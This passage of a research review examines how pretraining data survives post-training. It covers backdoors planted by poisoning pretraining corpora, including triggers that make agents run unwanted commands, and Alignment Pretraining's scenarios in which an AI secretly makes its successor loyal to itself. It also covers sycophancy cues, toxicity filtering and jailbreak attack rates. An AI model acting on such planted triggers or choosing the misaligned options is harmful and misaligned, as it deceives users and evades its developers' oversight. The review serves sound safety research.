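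Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could distinguish revival from collapse. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while penalising any change in how it plays other characters. If the assistant became malicious while its other roles stayed distinct and stable, that would show that a dark character can take over without collapse. If the assistant stayed well-behaved, collapse may be a necessary part of the process, provided that the model had still learned the narrow bad advice, a condition that Nadaf's intervention did not meet.

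Neither outcome would show that the character came from pretraining. To show that, researchers would need to apply the same harmful fine-tuning to a model pretrained without such characters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest. It compares four models with different pretraining data, including one whose data was filtered. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no pretraining condition consistently helped. But the study tests the effects of pretraining text about AI, and a filter for that subject would presumably leave in the villains of ordinary fiction. Removing those villains too would also remove much literature, satire and testimony about abuse. If a model pretrained without any villains became misaligned just as easily, they could not be the explanation.

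## Following planted pretraining material through post-training

It is hard to prove that a trait came from pretraining when nobody can list the documents that taught it. Researchers can get around this by writing documents that teach a model something new, planting them in the corpus before pretraining, and checking after post-training whether the model shows what they taught.

Planting gives causal evidence that observing a released model cannot. The researchers know what the planted documents contain and their share of the corpus (the dose), and they can pretrain a clean twin, a never-exposed model, on the same corpus without them. If a behaviour appears in the planted model but not in the twin, it comes from the planted documents or from chance differences between the two training runs. But planted documents, like the plot twists of Jain and colleagues, usually repeat one clear lesson,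 whereas natural prejudice and abuse appear alongside text that opposes them. Planting is therefore better evidence of what can survive post-training than of how much natural content does survive.

### Four planted behaviours

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens in most runs. It taught each model that saw it one of four behaviours, three of which depended on a cue in the prompt. The models then went through SFT and DPO on public data meant to make them helpful and harmless.

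| Planted behaviour | Needs a cue | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the contents of its own prompt | Yes | Persisted in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from the clean twin |
| Favouring one product or a false fact in certain comparisons | No | Persisted |

Text counts as gibberish here if another model, Llama 3, gives it an average probability of less than 1 percent per token. Without the cue, the planted models wrote as normally as the matching clean models, so an ordinary quality test would have found nothing wrong. Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses for this behaviour only. A dose of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 percent, which is a million tokens. That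 is very little text even for fine-tuning, so the volume of pretraining data, which is central to elasticity, does not explain why the behaviour lasted.

In this study, "persisted" means only that the planted model still differed measurably from the clean one after post-training. Base models do not hold conversations well, so the researchers could not measure most of the behaviours before SFT or determine what fraction of the original effect remained. The comparison for prompt repetition is less direct than the others because the clean models received a handwritten prompt designed to extract the same information. The result therefore shows that the planted cue worked better than an ordinary attack.

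### Why harmful compliance did not persist

Post-training directly opposed only one of the four behaviours, harmful compliance. The safety data trained the models to respond harmlessly to harmful requests, but presumably included nothing about gibberish after a cue or the planted preferences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the harmful compliance. Earlier in 2024, however, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had reported that safety training failed to remove cue-dependent behaviours from their models. They had planted those behaviours by fine-tuning on large amounts of bad data after pretraining, which may have a stronger effect than scattering a few documents through a pretraining corpus.

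However, the planted text still had some effect. When the cue followed a harmful request, the planted models responded very differently from their clean twins and often produced incoherent text, which a classifier for unsafe content does not flag. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, since they had trained on only about 5 percent of the corpus they drew from. If so, part of the apparent success of safety training came from the models never having properly learned the planted behaviour. Post-training the same models without any safety examples would test this. If they still could not write a coherent harmful answer after the cue, safety training had little to overwrite.

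### From chat models to agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning to the sequence and measured actions instead of text. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted text, again 0.1 percent of the corpus, associated a cue with an unwanted command. They ran each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted the prompts on which it issued the command at least once.

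In the strongest case, a model with 4 billion weights, the figure was 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. It was 51.9 percent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent with 0.6 billion. Clean models never issued the command. The planted models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of samples when the cue was absent, and they scored about the same as the clean models on general benchmarks.

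The amount of planted text alone did not determine these results. When Hu and colleagues used a different style of document at the same dose, the final figure for the largest model fell from 92.7 to 3.2 percent. With a different type of cue it fell to 10.5 percent, and with both changes it fell to zero. They tested lower doses only with the weaker type of cue and with one training run each. Those runs gave 20.0 percent at the usual dose, 0.8 percent at a tenth of it and 1.4 percent at a two-hundredth. The researchers attributed the slightly higher figure at the lowest dose to noise, and the 20.0 percent from the single run at the usual dose is almost twice the three-run average of 10.5 percent. So the behaviour can survive at a very low dose, but these runs cannot show how its strength depends on the dose.

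Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for security, because an attacker needs only one success, but it is a poor measure of whether training weakened a behaviour. If every prompt had a 20 percent chance of success per try, halving that chance would lower the 32-try figure only from 99.9 to 96.6 percent. If the tries are independent, an average success rate as low as 8 percent per try could produce the 92.7 percent figure. The nearly flat numbers show that training did not remove the behaviour, but it may have moderately weakened it.

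The figures were low straight after pretraining and rose during SFT. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figures to the base model not yet having learned the conversation format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands. Testing only the base model would have missed most of the planted behaviour, even though the clean twins show that it came from pretraining.

### When post-training targets the behaviour

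The agents' post-training data came from clean sources, so few if any gradient steps can have worked directly against the planted association. The results show that the association survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning that did not target it, but not that it would have survived training meant to remove it.

If developers discover an unwanted behaviour, they can train against it, and how much of it remains may depend on the method. Suppose that after some cue a model almost always gives a wrong one-token answer, and gives the right answer with a probability of one in a million. In SFT on the right answer, the gradient with respect to that answer's log-odds has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. The gradient is close to 1 at the start and remains large until the right answer has become common.

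In DPO, with the right answer as the chosen one and the wrong answer as the rejected one, the gap $r(y_c) - r(y_r)$ is the amount $\Delta$ by which the log-odds of the right answer have risen since training began. The gradient has size

$$\frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}},$$

which depends on how far the odds have moved and not on where they stand. With $\beta = 1$, a rise of 7 shrinks the gradient to less than 0.001. The loss is then almost zero, but the right answer still has a probability of only about 0.1 percent. The developer would see a training run that had apparently succeeded and a model that behaved as before. A smaller $\beta$ delays the fading. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient would not fade to the same extent until the log-odds had risen by about 70, and a rise of 14 is enough to make the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

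Reinforcement learning is limited in a different way, because it can reinforce the right answer only if the model sometimes gives it. GRPO, a common method in current post-training, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer in the group is the same, none is above average and the gradient from the reward is zero. Suppose each group has 8 answers and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right one. Only about one group in 125,000 would then contain it. If the model gave the wrong answer only 90 percent of the time, 57 percent of groups would contain a right one, and training could proceed normally.

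This arithmetic treats each answer separately, which a real network cannot do, so only experiments can show how much the method matters. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compares SFT, two reinforcement-learning methods (GRPO and PEARL) and gradient-ascent unlearning on a behaviour that depends on a cue. Every method uses the same 1,000 prompts containing the cue, paired with correct reasoning and the correct answer. SFT and the two reinforcement-learning methods have matched numbers of training steps. Both reinforcement-learning methods also run with and without one epoch of SFT beforehand. The runs without SFT are needed because a short SFT stage would give GRPO the variety of answers it needs, and a developer could then credit reinforcement learning with a change that SFT had made possible.

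All of these methods need examples that contain the cue. If the developer does not know when the behaviour occurs, as with the planted agents, SFT loses its advantage in the calculation.

### What people write about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* used the same approach to study writing about AI systems, which is a more natural kind of content than gibberish or stray commands. Much of this writing describes machines that deceive or overpower their makers. If a model learns from it how an AI is supposed to behave, it may behave that way once developers tell it that it is an AI.

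The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and each run took roughly 20,000 processor-hours. The first model was trained on ordinary web data. The second was trained on the same data after a blocklist had removed about 9 percent of the documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic text, which other language models had written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. This text described AI systems facing a high-stakes choice, and the systems acted badly in one model's data and well in the other's. Each document also explained why the AI had not taken the other option.

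The researchers wrote scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often a model chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO based on the Olmo 3 recipe. The researchers tested them with and without a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Other models received the synthetic text about misaligned AI only near the end of base training.

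| Share of misaligned choices | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
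| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

The main result is that, after the same post-training, the figure was 9 percent for the model with text about well-behaved AI and 34 percent for the model with ordinary data. The effect extended to scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered. On questions from a textbook that the researchers had deliberately not used in writing the documents, the figures were 7 and 31 percent.

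Post-training narrowed the differences. Before it, the odds of a misaligned choice were about 8 times as high in the model trained on ordinary data as in the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Afterwards they were between 3.5 and 5 times as high. The odds ratio between ordinary and filtered data fell from 1.8 to between 1.2 and 1.3. Under the theory of KL-regularised training, the differences should not narrow, but an SFT and DPO pipeline is not a strict test of that theory. For natural text about AI, which is closest to the usual meaning of undesirable content, the remaining difference was only 4 to 6 percentage points.

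The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and found that post-training removed most of the added text's effect on the scores. Their post-training data dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than with deception or power-seeking by an AI. They say this mismatch is a likely reason the well-behaved model became slightly worse after post-training without the instruction. It may also explain why the differences in misaligned choices lasted. Developers who trained directly against those choices might see smaller differences.

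### The model that saw more misalignment and ended up better

Before post-training, the model given text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was worse than the one given ordinary data, but afterward it was better, at 21 percent against 34 percent. If post-training only added a layer over what pretraining left, this model should have remained the worst of the four.

*Alignment Pretraining* offers a tentative explanation. Training on examples of an undesirable behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as other researchers have found for toxic text. A model that has clearly learned what a misbehaving AI does may also be better able to avoid acting like one.

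Some of the other results fit this explanation badly. Post-training did not directly target these behaviours, and this model's misalignment had already dropped sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the share of planted text stayed the same. The researchers found no configuration error that would account for the drop, and they say they have no clear explanation for several such changes. Text about misaligned AI had the expected effect when it was added late, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as much of it, so timing may matter more than amount. But timing mattered much less for text about well-behaved AI, which worked about as well when added after midtraining as when included throughout training.

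The baseline model's 34 percent may also overstate its inclination to misbehave. A model that always picks the first of two options scores exactly 50 percent when results are averaged over both orders, and the baseline, trained on ordinary data, had the strongest position preference of the researchers' own models, both before and after post-training. A model trained on many documents about such choices may have scored lower because it understood the questions better. The released Olmo 2 7B model, which was trained on none of these documents, scored 7.7 percent with the same instruction, so a low score is possible without planted text, given different pretraining and post-training.

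Each condition also had only one pretraining run, and the baseline came from an earlier project, so chance may account for part of the reversal. The large gap for well-behaved AI is better supported, because it appeared with and without filtering and at three points in training. It may still depend on how closely the documents resembled the tests, since the effect was much weaker when the researchers instead used long stories about virtuous AI companions.

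### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Alignment Pretraining* changed the corpus and kept the fine-tuning the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether a model's cognitive biases come from its base model, its instruction data or chance. They swapped the fine-tuning data of two existing base models, a method they call cross-tuning. Using existing models avoided the cost of pretraining, but it also meant that, despite the title, they planted no material in the pretraining data.

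A cognitive bias here is a kind of systematic departure from rational choice that psychologists have documented in people. To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it should be more than 74 percent. The difference between the average answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means the bias usually found in people. The researchers measured 32 biases this way.

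Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets. These were Tulu-2 (conversations), which OLMo's developers had used, and Flan (short tasks), which T5's developers had used. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 models, each with a list of 32 scores. Models with the same instruction data should have similar lists if biases come from that data, whereas models with the same base should have similar lists if biases come from pretraining.

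They compared the two groupings with the silhouette score. For a given model, let $a$ be the average distance to others in its group and $b$ the average distance to the other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all models, and it is 0 when the groups are no more distinct than chance and 1 when they are completely distinct. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. An algorithm that looked for the two most natural groups, without being told anything about the models, also reached 0.104, and with more detailed scores its groups matched the base models almost perfectly.

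The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to models with the other base, so most of the variation between models had some other source. Some of it was chance, since certain biases changed considerably between seeds. The paper's claim that models "overwhelmingly retain" their pretraining biases is stronger than these figures support.

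The design also favours the base model as the explanation in two ways. First, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between them. Second, the researchers used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, and this might change a model less than full fine-tuning would. However, they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, which weakens the second objection.

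The individual scores for belief bias show a pattern that the grouping hides. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Both base models scored close to zero on it. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still moved in the negative direction and most T5 models in the positive one. The base model therefore largely determined the direction of the bias, even though the bias was not visible until fine-tuning. The researchers call this a latent bias, a pattern that pretraining leaves in the model and fine-tuning brings out.

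### Faults that post-training adds

Some faults barely appear in base models. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, or a false record that the model had already chosen C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

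| Model family | Switches, base model | Switches, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model switched between 0.2 and 3.9 percent as often as the tuned model. These are counts, so a base model that knows fewer of the answers also has fewer chances to switch. OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage, allows a fairer comparison. Among questions that the model could answer without the cue, the base version switched on 5.3 percent and the SFT version on 57.7 percent. This elevenfold increase was the largest change between any two released stages, though the counts rose more, by about 25-fold from the base to the final version. SFT can therefore introduce faults, even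 though it looked like the most reliable way to correct a planted behaviour.

The planted agents' unwanted behaviour was also rare in the base model and common after SFT, even though it came entirely from pretraining, so a low rate in a base model doesn't prove that post-training created the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues have further evidence from the base model's activations. They used a probe on these activations alone to distinguish the prompts on which the tuned model switched from those on which it did not. Because some questions are harder than others, they ran the same probe on versions without the cue and took the difference.

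They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a switched case above an unswitched one, where guessing scores 0.5. In the four families with low base rates, the cue improved this probability by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the tuned models, a corresponding probe did 0.20 to 0.31 better than a random direction. The base model's direction for the bias was also nearly perpendicular to the tuned model's. The probe may have missed something, but the result makes it less likely that SFT merely uncovered a fully formed tendency. SFT may instead have made the models more responsive to everything in a conversation, including bad suggestions, which would make the bias partly a side effect of learning to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues do not rule this out.

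Their finding is compatible with the cross-tuning results because Gupta and colleagues studied when a bias becomes visible, while Itzhak and colleagues studied what makes one tuned model's biases differ from another's. Pretraining can shape how a model responds to fine-tuning even if the base model doesn't show the bias. To separate the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning to cue-following, researchers could apply identical SFT to several base models and compare how strongly each one learns to follow misleading cues.

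Qwen was the exception, as its base version switched more often than its tuned version. A base model is not always free of post-training influence. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base version may have picked up habits from those models' post-training. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, but comparing finished checkpoints cannot test it. One way to test it would be to pretrain an otherwise identical Qwen without the text that the earlier models wrote or selected.

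## Models pretrained on more or less toxic text

Researchers have planted documents in pretraining data to see what stays in a model, but developers usually want to remove offensive text from the corpus so that post-training has less to suppress. Gehman and colleagues had no version of GPT-2 trained on a cleaner corpus to compare against, but several groups have since pretrained otherwise similar models on corpora that differ in toxicity.

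### What a toxicity filter changes

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on different versions of C4, a public corpus of web pages. They scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API, the classifier used in RealToxicityPrompts, and removed those that scored above some threshold. For comparison, they also tried removing the least toxic documents instead. They measured how toxic each model's output was, then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples to test how well it recognised toxic text. Two of the four recognition tests appear below: ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, and the last round of DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples.

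| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Recognition, ToxiGen | Recognition, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 90.6 | 83.9 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 |
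| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 91.4 | 85.7 |

Longpre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generating less toxic text and recognising toxic text, but the two effects differ greatly in size. With a threshold of 0.5, toxic output on harmless prompts fell by more than a quarter, while the four recognition scores fell by only 0.6 to 2.3 points. Only the strictest filter greatly reduced recognition, mostly on DynaHate. Every model had been fine-tuned for the recognition task, but this did not fully make up for what the filter had removed.

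Filtering also lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.0 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.7 percent at 0.3. The researchers note that the smaller amount of text might explain the drop. It can't fully explain it, because removing the least toxic 8 percent of the text raised the average by 1.7 percent.

Comparing these models partly shows how much toxicity comes from toxic documents, which Gehman and colleagues could not determine. A model pretrained without any document that scored above 0.3 for toxicity still had a toxic output rate of 55 percent on toxic prompts. On the Pile, a corpus with more books and academic text, the same filter only lowered the rate from 88.9 to 78.5 percent. Much of the toxicity therefore comes from text that the classifier rates as acceptable, or from a general tendency to continue in the tone of the prompt. But these were base models, and the study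 did not test whether filtering still makes a difference after refusal training.

### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tracked their 1.7-billion-parameter models during and after post-training. They also rewrote most of the harmful text instead of dropping it.

The researchers first had to find the harmful text. They had one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models score sample web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained a small classifier on about 10,000 examples. They also had a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, score the pages directly, and took the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed pages. Some models gave too many false alarms. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade 4, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

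Llama-3.1-8B was more useful for rewriting. It turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and added context about why the content was harmful. A page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynchings to a child. For pages with scores of 4 or 5, a language model wrote dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles, which the researchers call moral education.

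The last component was a tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at about 5 percent of the positions in harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two. When the model generates text, a method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely each one is to be followed by the tag, and drops the half most likely to be. The tags mark harmful text but don't replace it, so a model trained with them has still been exposed to that text.

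Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gave a harmful answer, at three points. Straight after pretraining, it was 44 percent for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11 percent for a safety-pretrained one. All models then had the usual chat training with refusal examples, after which the paper describes their rates as near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the rate rose to 38.8 percent for the ordinary model but only to 8.4 percent for the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam. The abstract gives these last two figures without mentioning that they were measured after the GSM8K fine-tuning. The paper also says that this fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate, which would put the earlier rate at about 10 percent instead of near zero.

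### Which components did the work

The researchers added the components one at a time and repeated the last test:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral-education articles added | 20.0% |
| With tags added, using SafeBeam | about 8% |

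Filtering alone did not help. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it, but a difference of 5 points between two pretraining runs could also be due to chance.

The largest fall in the rate, about 12 points, came with the tags, although the paper attributes the largest gain to moral education. The rate fell by only 5.1 points at the moral education step, compared with 8.5 points for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. Part of the fall that came with the tags is due to SafeBeam, which changes how the model chooses its words without changing its weights, as PPLM did with GPT-2. Anyone who has the weights can therefore leave SafeBeam out. Pretraining on the tags also mattered. When the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the rate after mathematics training was about 30 percent.

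Most of the improvement therefore came from material added to the corpus. This matches *Alignment Pretraining*, in which adding stories of well-behaved AI changed the models much more than filtering did. It also means that *Safety Pretraining* tested very early refusal training as much as it tested cleaner data.

### When to start

Maini and colleagues used their new data from the first token onwards. Five of them returned to the question of timing in Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained similar models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0, 20 or 60 percent of them. Until then, each model saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. The best starting point depended on the test:

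| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After chat and refusal training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data introduced too early may interfere with basic language learning, so that the model learns shallow rules for spotting harm. A model that already has stable concepts might connect the safety data to them more deeply. SafeBeam depends on how reliably the model predicts the tag, which should improve with more training with the tag. A linear probe supports this second explanation, since it separated safe from harmful text best in the model that had tags from the start. The explanation for ordinary decoding remains a guess, and neither explanation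 fits the results for optimised attack strings very well.

Models that start training on safety data earlier also see more of it in total. The researchers argue that the amount can't explain the results because more data did not consistently make models safer. However, their error bars for ordinary decoding show variation across repeated samples from the same models, not across repeated pretraining runs, so some of the differences between starting points may be chance.

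The study also has some evidence that rewriting preserves facts that filtering would remove. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model trained with rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7 percent and the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0 percent. But Maini and colleagues found almost no loss from filtering on the same test (35.2 percent for ordinary web text and 34.6 percent for safe text only), so the effect may not be robust.

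### Passing the safety on

If safety data has to be added during pretraining, developers of existing models can't benefit from it without retraining from scratch. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried instead to transfer safety from one model to another. It used the model from *Safety Pretraining* as the teacher and SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, as the student.

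Their method is on-policy distillation. The student writes a continuation of a prompt from the safety corpus, and at every position the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training lowers

$$\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l),$$

where $p_l$ is the student's distribution at position $l$ and $q_l$ is the teacher's. The researchers combined this with ordinary chat and refusal training to keep the student useful. They then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K and averaged attack success over four benchmarks:

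| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher, after chat training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2 distilled on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SmolLM2 distilled on the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SmolLM2 distilled on its own text, from a teacher with only ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% |

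The last two rows show that the student needed both the right teacher and training on text it wrote itself. One reason may be that the student sometimes starts a response badly, and the teacher then shows it how to recover from that point. Ordinary refusal examples rarely include such corrections.

This result weakens the claim that safety has to come from pretraining. SmolLM2 had learned from ordinary web text, and the researchers did not remove any of what it had learned, but a later stage of training still made its refusals more durable. So a model's refusals can survive harmless fine-tuning even when the model still contains harmful content, and ordinary safety training may be weak partly because of how developers do it.

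The transfer was incomplete. For two larger Llama models, which use a different tokenizer from the teacher, distillation lowered attack success after mathematics training from 18.7 to 11.6 percent and from 16.7 to 11.9 percent. When the researchers mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data and tested SmolLM2 on similar harmful questions, the distilled version kept a small advantage at 10 percent harmful data, with attack success of 51.0 percent against 57.4 percent without distillation. At 20 percent and above, the advantage disappeared, while attack success against the teacher was still only 23.2 percent.

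The teacher is also a much weaker model, averaging 27 percent on general benchmarks compared with 48 percent for SmolLM2. The released SmolLM2 probably just had better or longer pretraining. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to safety pretraining, but that seems wrong because the ordinary baseline in *Safety Pretraining* scored about as low. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the baseline scored 27.4 percent, the safety-pretrained teacher 26.6, and SmolLM2 about 50. Comparisons between the teacher and SmolLM2 therefore do not isolate the effect of safety data.

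### Adding toxic text on purpose

All of these methods assume that less raw toxic text is better, or at least no worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite idea, that a model trained on more toxic text might be easier to correct. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in shares from 0 to 25 percent. They trained each version twice.

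They then tried several methods to reduce toxicity, including general SFT and DPO. They also tried inference-time intervention, a form of steering that finds directions associated with toxicity in the outputs of 30 attention heads and pushes the activations away from them as the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10 percent toxic data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means the method did more damage to the model's general ability.

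| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
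| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model pretrained with toxic data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic with every method. The benefit was largest with about 10 percent toxic data for steering and 10 to 15 percent for DPO. It shrank at higher percentages, but even with 20 percent toxic data the model was still less toxic after DPO than the clean one. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10 percent as a general rule, because the best percentage may differ for larger models and corpora.

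The same nominal steering strength did more damage to the model with toxic data, so comparing the models at equal strength overstates the gain from steering. It is fairer to compare them at equal loss. Medium steering of the model with toxic data and strong steering of the clean one both bring the loss to about 2.85. At that loss, the model with toxic data is much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The gain is clearer with weak steering, which made the model with toxic data about as good on RealToxicityPrompts as medium steering made the clean model, and did less damage.

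The DPO results support the idea most strongly, because the improvement was large and came with almost no increase in loss. The evidence on jailbreaks is weak. With strong steering, optimised attack strings worked on 46 percent of 200 harmful prompts for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the model pretrained on more toxic text, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, they worked on at least 80 percent of the prompts for both models.

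The study also lacks a control for the extra text. The models trained with 4chan posts had more data in total and more informal conversation, so it would help to compare them with models given the same amount of polite forum discussion instead.

### Why a clear concept is easier to suppress

Li and colleagues explain their results with the geometry of activations. Suppose a model represents toxicity as a direction $t$ and some useful concept, such as illness, as a direction $u$, both of length 1. Then $t \cdot h$ and $u \cdot h$ measure how strongly an activation $h$ expresses each concept. To lower toxicity by 2, steering subtracts $2t$ from $h$, which also changes the illness value $u \cdot h$ by $-2\,(t \cdot u)$.

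Lowering toxicity by 2 units also lowers illness by 1.6 units if the two directions are close together ($t \cdot u = 0.8$), but by only 0.4 if they are nearly perpendicular ($t \cdot u = 0.2$). A developer who could accept an illness loss of only 0.4 could lower toxicity by just 0.5 in the first case. Pushing perpendicular to $u$ would avoid the side effect, but in the first case the push would have to be about 1.7 times as long for the same reduction in toxicity, which may disturb other concepts.

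A model has more concepts than dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. With three concepts in a plane, for instance, some pair must have a product of at least 0.5 in size. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where the $v$ are the concepts' directions. They trained tiny transformers with four dimensions on 12 repeating sequences and made some of the sequences rarer than the rest. The rare ones were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell towards the average as they became more common. A corpus with very little toxic text might likewise leave toxicity mixed up with other concepts.

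In OLMo, however, the researchers measured how well probes trained on the attention heads recognised toxic text, not entanglement itself. The probes were slightly more accurate in the model with 25 percent toxic data than in the clean one, by about 1 percentage point on average, and more of its heads reached high accuracy. This shows that toxicity was easier to detect from its activations, which is related to low entanglement but not the same. The simple geometry also predicts that an equal push would damage the model with toxic data less, but it was damaged more, possibly because the same setting moved its activations further.

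### Do the results conflict?

Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that base models produce more toxic output when their corpus contains more toxic text. Sam and colleagues compared four base models and found that the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the other three were trained on refusals and rewritten pages, and none of the four was trained on unfiltered text.

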